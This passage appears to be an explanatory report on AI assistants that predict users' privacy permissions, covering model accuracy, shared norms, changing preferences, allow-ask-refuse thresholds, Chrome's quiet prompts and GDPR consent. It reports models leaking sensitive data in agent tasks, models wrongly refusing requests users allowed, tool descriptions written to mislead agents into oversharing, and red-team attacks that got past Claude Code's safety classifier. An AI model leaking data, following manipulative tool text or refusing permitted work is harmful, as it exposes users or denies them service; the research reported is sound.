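Wu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 85.1% for their survey model, but accuracy differs greatly between types of data. They also report how much participants' answers varied for some of these types. The middle column uses those figures to estimate how many participants gave the more common answer.

| Type of data | Gave the more common answer | Model's accuracy |
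|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and interests | 97% | 100% |
| Fitness goals | 94% | 100% |
| Travel destination | 93% | 95.5% |
| Travel itinerary | 62% | 75.9% |
| Driving licence number | 60% | 71.4% |
| Employment details | 54% | 63.6% |
| Payment details | 63% | 59.1% |

A model can be right without knowing anything about the user if nearly everyone gives the same answer, but if people split 63 to 37, it needs information about the individual to be right more than 63% of the time. The comparison is rough because the middle column probably covers all answers, while the accuracy covers only those that participants made permanent.

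People probably disagree most about high-stakes data because both sharing it and withholding it can cause problems. An assistant can't buy a ticket without a card number, but a thief could also use that number, and sensible people can weigh these risks differently. They have less reason to disagree about telling a film site that someone likes surfing, because either choice has little effect.

For the most sensitive data, the model mostly erred by refusing requests that participants had allowed. It refused 87.5% of such requests for payment details, 72.2% for personal identification numbers and 66.7% for driving licence numbers. Finance had the highest wrongful refusal rate of any domain (28.3%). The highest wrongful grant rate was in the social domain (23.3%), where the model seems to have treated the data as harmless.

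The figures for single types of data may be based on very few answers. For payment details, the smallest sample that fits both figures is 22 answers. In that sample, participants would have allowed 8 requests and refused 14, and the model would have refused 7 of the 8 and 12 of the 14. The model would have been right in 13 cases (59%), while always refusing would have been right in 14 (64%).

When most of an assistant's requests are easy to predict, its overall accuracy score barely reflects its weakness on the harder ones. For example, if its predictions are 98% accurate for 95 requests about uncontroversial data and 59% accurate for 5 requests about payment details, its overall accuracy is 96%, but the user would still find that it often gets purchases wrong.

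Answers from more people would show more precisely how opinion on payment details divides, but they wouldn't show which side a particular user is on. That user's own answers would help more, if they cover the relevant case. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* examines 20 errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had received 60 of each person's past answers. In 14 of the errors, the model wrongly treated different cases as equivalent. For example, it inferred that a user who shared contacts with close friends and parents would also share them with housemates.

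Disagreement doesn't explain every weak result. In smart-home tasks, about 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything, yet the model's accuracy was only 80.1%, even lower than in finance (81.5%). This is possibly because the researchers held out whole questions for testing. If a participant had answered only one smart-home question and it was held out, the model would have had no smart-home answers from that person to use.

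### People whose choices vary between domains

The model's accuracy averaged 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth of participants and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. It predicted every answer correctly for about one participant in eight, but for another participant it was right only 49.0% of the time.

That participant usually shared data in smart-home, travel and health tasks but refused in social, finance and shopping tasks. Wu and colleagues suspect that when most of the known answers came from the first group of domains, the model predicted approvals in the second group too, and that when most came from the second group, it predicted refusals in the first. The model correctly predicted 98.0% of the answers of another participant, whose approval rate hardly differed between domains.

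Variation between domains only partly explains the poor predictions, since 13.9% of the best-predicted participants also varied a great deal, compared with 22.2% of the worst-predicted. A designer could not have identified the hard-to-predict users with a questionnaire about their trust in AI, how often they used it or how much they cared about privacy, because the two groups did not differ significantly on these measures.

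The worst-predicted participants had shorter histories, with definite answers in an average of 9.4 tasks, compared with 11.7 for the best-predicted. More answers would probably help, especially from domains the history doesn't yet cover. But people who give fewer definite answers may also be less decided, in which case a longer history would contain more of their indecision.

Some people's answers conflict even within a domain. In one case from *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, a person refused to let a voice assistant's finance apps have bank details for making transactions, then allowed the same disclosure when no purpose was given. Contradictions like this accounted for 5 of the 20 errors the paper examines in its system, ARIEL. Collecting more answers of the same kind can't establish which of the two was the mistake.

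### Models that judge by shared norms

A model can also judge a request without information about the user, by predicting whether most people would find the disclosure appropriate. This is attractive for new users, who have no history. Researchers who apply contextual integrity to language models test this ability most often.

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes three early projects from 2024. ConfAIde showed that language models revealed private information in situations where people would not. AirGapAgent filtered the user's data before passing it to the assistant. PrivacyLens found that models that recognised a privacy norm when questioned about it could still break it while carrying out a task.

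These tests depend on where the norms come from. According to *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026), researchers usually encode fixed norms taken from laws, crowdsourced answers or their own judgement, and laws do not always match the norms people follow. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) reports that small variations can change a model's judgement of a norm.

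#### Agreement between people as the ceiling

For *PrivacyAlign*, 599 people compared pairs of messages that AI agents had written in 1,350 invented scenarios, and marked any message that leaked sensitive information. Two people judging the same message agreed 78.4% of the time.

This level of agreement between people limits how accurate any model can be without information about the individual. Such a model is most accurate when it gives the majority's answer for every message, which would match between 78% and 88% of individual judgements. The figure is 78% if people split evenly on some messages and agree completely on the rest, and 88% if opinion divides in the same proportion on every message.

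Leading models still made mistakes that most people would recognise. In one scenario, a charity worker told an agent to request a grant for a health fair, and GPT-5.5 included the charity's bank balance in the email. GPT-5.5 leaked sensitive information in 23.3% of the test scenarios, and in 14.5% when its instructions emphasised privacy. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 41.4% and 30.3%. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Tamber and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one model had leaked something.

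More data from many people helps a model learn the norm. Training on the human judgements raised three small models' agreement with people's leak labels from 44%–49% of messages to 77%–82%, which is already close to the ceiling. Tamber and colleagues suggest that the remaining disagreement may reflect legitimate differences between people, which a single training signal would average out.

People's shared sense of what is appropriate can be a poor guide to a company's rule. Hemken, Koneru and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Large Language Model Keep My Secrets?*, gave 23 students emails requesting company data. The students' decisions matched the dataset's labels 79% of the time when they had the relevant company rule, but only 56% without it, barely better than guessing. Even without the rule, an average of 72% of students chose the more popular answer to each email, compared with about 62%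 if they had all guessed, so they had some shared sense of what was appropriate.

A Llama 3 model trained on similar examples reached 98%, but it probably learned patterns in the data rather than better judgement. Another language model had generated the data, which Hemken and colleagues describe as repetitive.

#### Matching the average person

In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) had 677 people and 13 language models rate how private various texts were on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement between pairs of people averaged only 0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is agreement by chance. The models tended to rate texts as more private than people did.

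*Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) compared a small model with the same human ratings. The model's agreement (alpha) was 0.737 with the average rating of each text but 0.514 with individual people's ratings. Averaging removes most of the differences between people, so a model can match the average closely without predicting any one person well.

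The difficult cases are again those where people disagree. In *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (2025), many models were almost perfect on questions where all five human raters agreed, and differed from one another mainly on questions where the raters disagreed.

### When the norm is right but the person differs

Suppose 90 of 100 people would let an assistant give a restaurant their phone number to book a table. A model that follows the norm shares the number for all 100. It predicts the norm correctly and is right for 90 people, but it is wrong for the other ten every time they book. Because the errors always affect the same people, they do not even out over many requests as random errors would.

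*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* measures how much worse predictions become when they ignore such differences. It used answers from 500 people in the smart-home survey, who judged 1,765 of 5,000 test requests acceptable and 3,235 unacceptable. The table gives GPT-5's F1 scores separately for approvals and refusals. F1 combines precision with the share of actual cases found. The last two rows are calculated from the counts.

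| Basis for the decision | F1 for approvals | F1 for refusals |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own idea of the norms | 27.1% | 78.3% |
| A list of norms from the survey | 58.4% | 71.1% |
| 60 of the person's past answers | 79.0% | 90.6% |
| Always allow | 52.2% | 0% |
| Always refuse | 0% | 78.6% |

When GPT-5 relied on its own idea of the norms, it predicted refusals no better than a rule that always refuses, and it missed most approvals. Giving it the list of norms improved its predictions of approvals but made its predictions of refusals less accurate. Giving it the person's past answers improved both. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also predicted much better from past answers than from norms.

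These models date from 2025, and newer ones may predict the norms better, but that would not identify the people who depart from them. Flemings and Annavaram tested four newer models without giving them information about the user. The people most concerned about privacy, with whom an assistant should be most careful, were among those the models predicted worst. The models matched their answers 33.9% of the time, compared with 39.9% for people with moderate privacy concerns and moderate AI experience.

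The models did worst on heavy AI users, even when given information about people's attitudes and experience. Flemings and Annavaram suggest that the models inferred willingness to share from familiarity with AI, although many of these users were more restrictive than the models predicted.

When a prediction is wrong because a person differs from the norm, evidence about that person can correct it, but more evidence about the norm cannot. In tests by Fawaz and colleagues, models given short descriptions based on people's earlier answers were 6 to 17 percentage points more accurate than the same kind of model without personal information. A norm may still be a reasonable starting point for a new user if her own answers soon replace it.

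### Changes over time

A correct prediction can become wrong even if the request stays the same. Wu and colleagues give the example of a trusted recipient who becomes untrusted. A user may leave an employer, fall out with a friend or read that a company has sold its customers' data. Her past approvals were right when she gave them, but they now lead to wrong predictions.

A life event can also change what counts as sensitive. *Towards Usable Privacy Management for IoT TAPs* (2025) describes an app that posts a user's location to Slack, a workplace messaging service, at regular intervals. The user consents when she installs it, but her location may later become sensitive. If she starts visiting a cancer clinic, for example, the app would reveal an illness by sending the same kind of data to the same colleagues.

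Existing tests provide little evidence of how often this happens, because surveys usually question each person only once. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* reports that its authors know of no public dataset that records the same users' privacy preferences over time. Such data would help researchers estimate how quickly old answers become outdated, but an assistant couldn't use it to detect that its own user has just changed her mind.

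An agent's own conduct may also change preferences. In the MIRA survey, 68.0% of participants chose "never share" at least once in tasks without planted data, and 78.8% did so in tasks with it, even though there were only a third as many tasks with planted data. Wu and colleagues conclude that an agent's mistakes make people less willing to grant permissions. However, participants may have refused the planted items simply because they were unnecessary, not because they trusted the agent less.

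#### How automatic decisions hide a change

Automatic decisions make changes in a user's preferences harder to detect because they replace the answers that would reveal those changes. Suppose an assistant stops asking about a kind of request once the user has answered 20 of them, and then grants such requests as long as at least 90% of the recorded answers are approvals. In January, Maya answers 20 requests to share her location with her partner and approves 19 (95%). By June, the assistant has shared it automatically another 80 times, and she was happy with every one.

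In June, Maya and her partner separate, and she no longer wants him to know where she is. The assistant receives ten requests a week for her location but passes none of them on to her, so the record stays at 95% and the assistant keeps sharing. After ten weeks, it has wrongly shared her location 100 times, and nothing in the record shows a problem.

The loop is worse if the system counts its own decisions as approvals. By June, the record contains 99 approvals in 100 decisions, and ten weeks later it contains 199 in 200. The model's confidence appears to rise even though every new decision is wrong. Anyone who measured its accuracy against this record would find almost no errors.

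Maya may eventually notice and start overruling the assistant. If the record contains only her own answers, two refusals bring it below 90%. If it also includes the automatic decisions, she needs 11 refusals in June, or 22 if she notices only after ten weeks.

Wrongful denials of permission are easier to correct than wrongful grants. If the assistant wrongly withholds Maya's location from a taxi driver, the driver rings to ask where she is. A wrongful grant usually has no visible effect, so users' corrections will tend to push a model towards allowing more.

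More data of the wrong kind therefore reinforces the error. The assistant needs fresh answers from Maya, and *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* suggests periodically asking the user to confirm the assistant's decisions. If the assistant asked Maya about one request in 20, chosen at random, and learned only from her answers, it would collect the two refusals after about 40 requests, or four weeks. By then it would still have shared her location about 38 times. Asking about one request in five would reduce this to about eight times, but the assistant would have to ask her four times as often.

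### Context written by people who want access

A context classifier relies on a description of the request, and the party seeking the data may have written part of that description. For example, a travel tool's description lists the information the tool needs to make a booking. Wu and colleagues assume that such tools may be dishonest or compromised, and note that even an honest but vague description can lead an agent to share too much.

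In Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission*, Brian Sathianathan, chief technology officer of Iterate.ai, warns that outside material can gradually change which data a model treats as necessary. The system may then appear to follow the user's preferences even though someone else has influenced the result. He gives no measurements, but the concern is plausible because people also misjudge which data is necessary. Participants in the MIRA survey usually shared unnecessary data when they believed the task required it.

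More training examples offer limited protection against misleading descriptions, because a party that wants access can change its description once the model learns to distrust the old one. If misleading descriptions led users to approve earlier requests, a model trained on those approvals also learns to approve similar requests.

Designers can reduce the risk by basing predictions on facts that other software can check, such as the recipient's identity. ARIEL reduces each request to five fields and relies on other parts of the system to verify who is asking. Wu and colleagues point out that the wording of a request no longer affects their collaborative filtering model once the system has assigned the data to a standard category. But a misleading description could still cause the system to choose the wrong category.

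### The record of permissions is itself sensitive

A model that predicts what a user wants to keep private needs a record of what she has shared and refused to share, and that record can itself reveal a good deal about her. For example, the MIRA survey included a tool called PregnancyPal, and a log entry showing that someone refused to share data with such an app still suggests that she may be pregnant. A list of "never share" answers also shows which subjects a person most wants to protect.

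Collaborative filtering adds to the risk because it has to pool answers from many users. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* criticises older privacy assistants for making users upload their preferences and decisions to a central organisation.

Someone who cannot read the record may still learn from the decisions. In the Help Net Security article, Sathianathan argues that an attacker who observes a company's permission model could infer how the company handles sensitive data. He recommends running such models on the company's own hardware.

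A summary reveals less than a full log. For example, the short descriptions that Fawaz and colleagues use leave out the exact past interactions. But a sentence such as "refuses to share health information with her employer" could still harm the user if her employer read it.

Each answer that improves the predictions also adds to what a leak would expose. Old answers are the easiest to give up, since they are the most likely to be out of date. Deleting them would limit the damage from a leak and help the model adapt faster when the user's circumstances change, but the assistant would have to ask her again about requests she rarely receives.

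## When should the system decide, and when should it ask?

A system should ask when it is unsure, when a mistake would be worse than an interruption, and when the user is likely to read the question. If she usually approves without reading, refusing can be better than asking. Simple arithmetic can set the thresholds for acting, asking and refusing, but only if the model's probabilities are accurate.

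### The cost of each choice

Let *p* be the probability that the user would endorse a request on review. Let *G* be the loss from wrongly granting a request, *R* the loss from wrongly refusing one, and *c* the loss from asking her, including the interruption. Suppose for now that she always answers as she would on review.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Allow | (1 − *p*)*G* |
| Refuse | *pR* |
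| Ask | *c* |

The choice depends on *p*, the probability that the user would approve the request, and on the losses from a wrongful grant (*G*), a wrongful refusal (*R*) and a question (*c*). Allowing has a lower expected loss than asking when *p* is above 1 − *c*/*G*, and refusing has a lower expected loss than asking when *p* is below *c*/*R*. If *G* is 20, *R* is 1 and *c* is 0.3, the system should allow the request when *p* is above 0.985, refuse it when *p* is below 0.3, and ask in between.

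The thresholds depend on the request. The classifier in the first example gave 0.60 for sending the traveller's passport number and 0.95 for reading her June calendar. With a penalty of 20 for a wrongful grant, the system should ask about both. But if the penalty for wrongly reading her calendar is only 2, the threshold for allowing that request falls to 0.85, so the system can read the calendar without asking.

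A question is worth asking only if *c* is less than *GR*/(*G* + *R*). If *G* and *R*, the losses from the two kinds of error, are both 0.5, that limit is 0.25, so a question with a *c* of 0.3 isn't worth asking at any probability.

The burden of a question, *c*, also varies. *Shhh... be quiet!* (Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues, 2021), a study of permission prompts in Google's Chrome browser, cites a laboratory experiment on timing. People interrupted during a task reported up to 106% more annoyance than people interrupted between tasks, and made twice as many errors. An assistant could therefore lower *c* by saving its questions for a natural break. *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (2024), which draws on responses from 25,706 Chrome users, reports that people find prompts more annoying when they don't allow the request. So *c* may be higher than average for requests that the user will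 probably refuse.

### When the user misses bad requests

If the user approves a share *m* of the requests she would refuse on review, the expected loss from asking is *c* + (1 − *p*)*mG*, because the interruption doesn't prevent every wrongful grant.

In Anthropic's coding trial, testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so *m* = 0.864. The next table uses this *m* for a request with *p* = 0.9 and the same costs as before.

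| Choice | User always answers well | User misses 86.4% of bad requests |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Refuse | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ask | 0.30 | 2.03 |

Asking goes from the best choice to the worst. With these numbers, asking such an inattentive user is never worthwhile, whatever the value of *p*.

| Bad requests the user misses | Refuse | Ask | Allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | below 0.300 | 0.300 to 0.985 | above 0.985 |
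| 40% | below 0.922 | 0.922 to 0.975 | above 0.975 |
| 86.4% | below 0.952 | never | above 0.952 |

As the user becomes less attentive, the system replaces most of its questions with refusals, because a wrongful grant is so much worse than a wrongful refusal. With the penalties used here, no question is worth asking unless the user stops at least 31.5% of bad requests.

The 86.4% figure comes from a coding trial and may be far too high for a plain question about a passport. In Yan's experiment, which described actions in ordinary language, people who decided on every action approved 40% of those that went beyond the task. People may have wanted some of the actions they approved, so 40% is also a rough guide. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on which figure is closer to the true rate, so a designer should test how well users answer the actual prompt.

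The formula also treats each question as independent. In Anthropic's trial, testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts than early on. Each unnecessary question therefore also makes the user's later answers less reliable.

### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

The rule needs calibrated probabilities. A model is calibrated if, among the requests it scores at 0.9, the user would endorse about 90%. Calibration differs from accuracy. If the user endorses 70% of all requests, a model that gives every request 0.7 is calibrated, but its scores don't show which ones the user would endorse.

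Overconfidence leads to large losses when the model reports probabilities near 1. Suppose a model reports a 0.99 probability of endorsement for a group of requests, but the user would endorse only 93% of them. The system allows them all, with an average loss of 1.40 per request, compared with 0.30 for asking an attentive user.

Such errors are also hard to detect. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of automatic grants are wrongful, a designer needs about 200 reviewed grants with no errors. Few users would review that many, so the designer has to combine results from many people. A model can then look calibrated on average while being overconfident about the users who are hardest to predict.

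Designers can get a confidence score from a language model by asking it to state one, as Wu and colleagues did, or by reading the probability it assigns to the word "allow" or "deny" in its answer. Groschupp and colleagues used the second method, citing evidence that it is more reliable in safety-critical settings.

Their results varied by model. GPT-4o was more confident on requests where more participants agreed with its decision (a correlation of 0.51), but GPT-4.1 showed almost no correlation (−0.02). GPT-5 did not provide these probabilities. Groschupp and colleagues cite research suggesting that confidence tracks uncertainty less well in models built for reasoning.

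Even if a model's confidence correlates well with users' agreement, it may not be calibrated. GPT-4o's average confidence was 86.5%, but without a privacy statement it matched only 66.5% of individual decisions. If a designer treated its confidence as the probability that a particular user would agree, the system would allow far too much.

The stated confidence scores in the survey about MIRA, the imaginary assistant, look more reliable at the top of the scale. Predictions from the language model alone with a confidence of at least 0.90 were right 89.9% of the time, so those scores were only slightly overconfident. The hybrid, which also used predictions from similar people, was right 94.4% of the time when its confidence was at least 0.91. Neither study reports accuracy separately for each level of confidence, which would test the scores directly.

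Both studies also compare confidence with people's first answers, but the *p* in the rule refers to what people would endorse on review. Nora approved 93 of her 100 requests but would endorse only 80 on review. A model perfectly calibrated to her log would have an average confidence of 0.93, which is 13 points too high.

### Deciding only the confident cases

A system that acts only on confident predictions makes fewer mistakes but asks more questions. The table shows the best accuracy Wu and colleagues report for each of their models when it could leave uncertain requests to the user.

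| Model | Accuracy on the requests it decided | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the user's history | 89.9% | 18.8% |
| Hybrid | 94.4% | 25.9% |
| Collaborative filtering | 95.8% | 27.3% |

The hybrid was the most accurate when it had to decide every case, but collaborative filtering was better at identifying the cases it would decide correctly.

Out of 100 requests, the hybrid would decide 26, get one or two wrong, and ask about the other 74. If it decided all 100, it would get 15 wrong. Avoiding each error therefore takes between five and six questions. With a penalty of 0.3 per question, asking is worthwhile to avoid a wrongful grant, which has a penalty of 20, but not a wrongful refusal, which has a penalty of 1.

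The hybrid's accuracy of 94.4% is also below the 98.5% that the rule requires before the system allows a request when a wrongful grant costs 20. If the hybrid's grants are right as often as its decisions overall, it is accurate enough only when a wrongful grant costs about 5 or less.

The real coverage would be lower than 25.9%, because the test left out the 55.5% of requests that participants wanted to decide again next time. An assistant that respected this wish would decide only about 12% of all requests.

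Wu and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each user or domain, and perhaps making no predictions about data that people disagree about, such as payment details. That would help because a single threshold ignores differences in both stakes and predictability.

The costs can also be applied to all 7,563 answers in the survey test. The next table treats participants' answers as correct.

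| Policy | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Ask every time, and the user always answers well | 2,269 |
| Refuse everything | 5,244 |
| Let the hybrid decide everything | 7,816 |
| Ask every time, and the user misses 86.4% of bad requests | 42,341 |
| Allow everything | 46,380 |

The hybrid does much better than an inattentive user and much worse than an attentive one. It also does worse than refusing everything, because Wu and colleagues did not tune it for scoring in which a wrongful grant counts 20 times as much as a wrongful refusal. But an assistant that refused everything would be useless, so a weight of 1 per wrongful refusal makes sense only when refusals are occasional.

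### A system that makes no wrongful grants

Groschupp and colleagues report a setting in which GPT-4o, given users' privacy statements, decided 64.3% of requests and wrongly allowed none. The system accepted the model's decision to allow a request only at 100% confidence, but accepted a refusal at 50% or more. The model wrongly refused 30% of the requests it decided.

At this setting, the system avoids wrongful grants by leaving almost every grant to the user. It accepts every refusal, because with only two options, the one the model chooses has a probability of at least 50%. The model's refusals make up about 64% of all requests, which matches the system's coverage. Its wrongful refusals make up 19.2% of all requests, or about 30% of the 64.3% covered, which matches the system's error rate.

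For every 100 requests, the outcome is roughly as follows.

| | User would allow | User would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| System refuses | 19 | 45 |
| System asks the user | 25 | 11 |
| System allows | about 0 | about 0 |

The system blocks 19 of the 44 requests the user would allow (about 43%), but it reduces the number of questions from 100 to 36. Under the penalties used above, those refusals and questions total about 30, the same as asking an attentive user about everything. The arrangement is worthwhile if she reads 36 questions more carefully than she would read 100, or if an unnecessary refusal deserves a smaller penalty than assumed. Groschupp and colleagues recommend a high threshold for allowing and a moderate one for refusing where security matters most.

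### Fixed prohibitions with a model inside them

Some designs reduce the number of close decisions instead of looking for a better threshold. Amazon's Kiro, for example, lets the user prohibit a few things outright, and a model can approve, block or ask about anything the user's rules don't settle.

Prohibitions suit requests that would be disastrous to grant wrongly. If the harm of a wrongful grant is set at 1,000, the system should allow a request only when the model's estimated probability that granting it is right exceeds 0.9997. A designer would need about 10,000 reviewed grants without an error to show that a model met that standard, so a prohibition that applies whatever the model estimates is more sensible.

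An outside test of Claude Code's classifier supports keeping such rules. Anthropic reports that the AI safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with artificial attacks designed to defeat it. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Real actions are rarely so malicious, but a user who never wants her files to leave her computer may not accept even a much lower miss rate. Claude Code's written deny rules don't depend on the classifier, but its "hard" denials do, because the classifier has to recognise the forbidden action.

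The user has to write only a few rules, but they need to be narrow, because "never" rules in Yan's experiment also blocked actions that the tasks required. Neither Anthropic's trial nor Yan's experiment compared rules plus a model with either one alone, so the evidence for combining them comes from tests of the separate parts.

### Recommended settings that the user edits

A system can also propose a full set of permissions for the user to correct. Smullen and colleagues write that phone users already face too many settings, yet these settings still don't capture their preferences accurately. They study how far machine-learning recommendations can ease this trade-off between accuracy and the number of settings.

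Liu, Sadeh and colleagues tested their profile-based privacy assistant with 84 Android users. Campus Technology's *Assistance, Please! Smartphone Users Prefer Help with Privacy Settings* (2016) reports that the assistant asked users how comfortable they were granting permissions, then recommended settings, and that users adopted 79% of them. Daily reminders then encouraged users to review their settings, but they changed only 5% of those the assistant had recommended.

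These results show that people accept recommended settings and keep them. It is less certain that the settings match their wishes, because a recommendation works much like a default. In the gift-card experiment, 90% of the shoppers who started with the identified card also kept it. A researcher could separate agreement from deference by giving some users the recommendations for a different profile. If they accepted nearly as many, the 79% would mostly reflect deference.

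With this design, the user has one short conversation and does one review, usually before seeing any real requests. It therefore works better for stable preferences about familiar data than for an agent's unexpected requests.

### Quieter prompts in Chrome

Chrome uses predictions to decide how noticeably to ask. Websites need permission to send notifications, and these requests made up 74% of Chrome's permission prompts in March 2020. Users granted only 10% of them on computers and 21% on Android phones. For requests that users are unlikely to grant, Chrome now blocks notifications and shows a small sign that it has done so. The site stays blocked unless the user clicks on the sign and allows notifications.

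Bilogrevic and colleagues first tried quiet prompts for every notification request among users of a trial version of Chrome. Grants fell by 79% to 98%, depending on the design. Some of the lost grants would probably have been careless taps on the old prompt, while others would have come from people who wanted notifications but missed the quiet one. The experiment can't separate the two groups, but it shows that making a prompt quiet strongly affects how often people grant permission.

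In a ten-day experiment with more than 40 million users, Chrome then showed the quiet prompt on sites whose requests most people blocked, and to users who had blocked three requests in a row within 28 days. Users could also turn it on themselves. On Android, the average share of prompts that users blocked fell from 56.1% to 38.5%, while the share they granted fell only from 20.1% to 19.1%. On computers, the share granted fell from 10% to 9.8%.

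*Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that replaced the three-blocks rule. The model estimates whether a user will grant a request, based on her recent responses to prompts, the type of permission and device, and whether she had just clicked or typed something. It runs only for users who have seen at least four full prompts in 28 days. On computers in June 2023, it set the style of 43% of notification prompts and made 96% of those quiet.

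Harbach and colleagues report 99% precision for the model because users granted only 1% of the requests it made quiet. This overstates the model's precision, because a quiet prompt itself discourages grants. In the first test, the animated icon cut grants by 79%. If the newer design discourages them as strongly, users would have granted nearly 5% of the same requests in a full prompt, which is close to the error rate Google allowed when it trained the model.

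A survey shown alongside quiet prompts collected 13,109 usable responses from 156 countries. Both of its versions asked whether people had noticed the prompt, but each of the other questions went to only about half of the respondents.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Had not noticed the quiet prompt | 51% |
| Found the blocking at least moderately helpful | 84% |
| Felt very or extremely uneasy about it | 10% |
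| Were very or extremely likely to allow the site's request | 25% |
| Chose a useful first step for reversing the block | 40% |

Harbach and colleagues suggest that the privacy paradox may explain why 25% of respondents said they would probably allow the request when users in general granted only 1%. The other answers suggest a simpler explanation, since half of the respondents had missed the prompt and most didn't know how to reverse it. Only 1.3% of the people invited took part, so the percentages may not hold for other Chrome users.

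According to Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, models on the user's device can now score a permission request's relevance before a model on Google's servers estimates how likely the user is to grant it. In *Lighter notification prompts on Android*, Agarwal and Sartori (2026) announce a less intrusive prompt, starting in Chrome 155, that offers "Allow" or "Manage". They report that people understand it about as well as the old one.

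Quiet prompts require almost no effort from the user, and there is strong evidence that they reduce interruptions. They work because missing a notification usually does little harm and the user can change her mind later. An assistant could treat optional data the same way, for example by leaving a hotel's request for her birthday in a list. But if a booking can't continue without her card number, a quiet prompt would stall the task without her noticing.

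### Later review and revocation

A system can grant a standing permission without asking first and check later whether the user still wants it. Google's *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* describes a feature that withdraws a site's notification permission when the site sends many notifications and the user rarely responds. Chrome tells users when it removes a permission, and they can restore it. Google reports that users interact with less than 1% of all notifications, which suggests that many of these permissions are no longer useful to them. The figure doesn't show how often the feature removes a permission the user wants, since users may read notifications without clicking on them.

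Reviewing permissions reduces the harm from a wrongful grant by ending it sooner. Suppose an unwanted permission to read the traveller's location does 1 unit of harm a week. If the permission lasts a year, it does 52 units of harm, and the system should grant it without asking only if the probability that she wants it is above 0.994. If she reliably removes unwanted permissions every four weeks, the harm is at most 4 units and the threshold falls to 0.925. The system can then ask fewer questions at the start and leave the rest for when she isn't busy.

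The user does have to carry out the reviews, or at least notice when the system withdraws something she needs. Wu and colleagues also call for controls that let users revoke permissions and correct the model, but they leave the design to future work. Revoking a permission can stop the assistant from sharing her location next month, but it can't retrieve a passport number the assistant has already sent.

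## Can a predicted permission count as consent?

Under EU data protection law, a model's prediction that a user would agree probably does not count as her consent, however accurate it is, because the law requires her to do something that shows agreement. No regulator appears to have settled this question for AI assistants, though, and many disclosures don't need consent.

Consent is one of the legal grounds on which an organisation may process personal data, and it differs from a permission in the assistant's software. Even if the software permits the traveller's assistant to send her date of birth to a hotel, the hotel still needs a legal ground to keep and use it.

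### What the law asks of consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets four conditions, and consent is invalid if any of them is missing. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, summarises them for organisations. According to the EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), consent must be:

- **Freely given:** the person can refuse or withdraw without suffering for it. A photo-editing app can't insist on location tracking that photo editing doesn't need.
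- **Specific:** each purpose needs its own consent, and a vague one such as "improving user experience" isn't enough.
- **Informed:** the person knows beforehand who will control the data, what type of data it is, what it is for and that she can withdraw.
- **Unambiguous:** she takes a clear affirmative action. Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes don't count.

The rule on pre-ticked boxes comes from a case about Planet49, a German company that ran online prize draws. Its entry page had a pre-ticked box for consenting to advertising cookies. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Storing cookies requires internet users’ active consent* (2019) reports the ruling that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent. Pressing the button to enter the draw was not valid consent to the cookies either, because consent has to be specific.

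According to HSF Kramer's *Cookie consent clarity active consent is required* (2019), the court reasoned that an indication of someone's wishes requires active behaviour. It added that nobody could tell objectively whether a user who left a pre-ticked box ticked had agreed, since she might have ignored the message. An accurate classifier weakens the second reason but not the first. Even if a model could predict with 99% confidence that the user agreed, she wouldn't have done anything to express that agreement.

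India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 similarly requires consent to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, with a clear affirmative action. The Act also limits consent to the data needed for the stated purpose, so even the traveller's own tap on "Allow" could not cover a passport number that a domestic booking doesn't require. The Act covers consent in section 6 and "legitimate uses" in section 7 (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*).

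### Switching on a model

Suppose the traveller turns on a setting called "Let the assistant decide what to share". Three weeks later, a hotel asks for her date of birth for its marketing list. The model estimates a 97% chance that she would agree, and sends it.

Her choice may have been free, if she could have kept ordinary prompts and could book the room without joining the hotel's marketing list. It was hardly specific, because the setting covers every recipient and purpose. It wasn't informed, because she had never heard of the hotel when she turned the setting on. Turning it on was a clear action, but it showed agreement only to the use of a model. By the reasoning in the Planet49 case, it didn't show agreement to hotel marketing, just as entering a prize draw doesn't show agreement to cookies.

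A narrower instruction comes closer to consent. "Give my date of birth to airlines I book with, to issue the ticket" names the data, the kind of recipient and the purpose. The model then only has to check whether a request fits, which is more like following an instruction than predicting what the user wants. The instruction may still fall short, because informed consent normally requires the user to know the organisation's identity as well as its type.

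Article 7 of the GDPR, *Conditions for consent*, also requires an organisation that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate it. If the assistant sends the same "yes" whether the traveller tapped it or the model predicted it, the hotel can't show which happened.

These difficulties affect only grants, because a model doesn't need anyone's consent to refuse. Morel and Fischer-Hübner (2023), in *Automating privacy decisions*, mention a Firefox feature that refuses cookie banners wherever it can but accepts when it finds no other choice, and only the acceptances raise the question of consent.

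### When another legal ground applies

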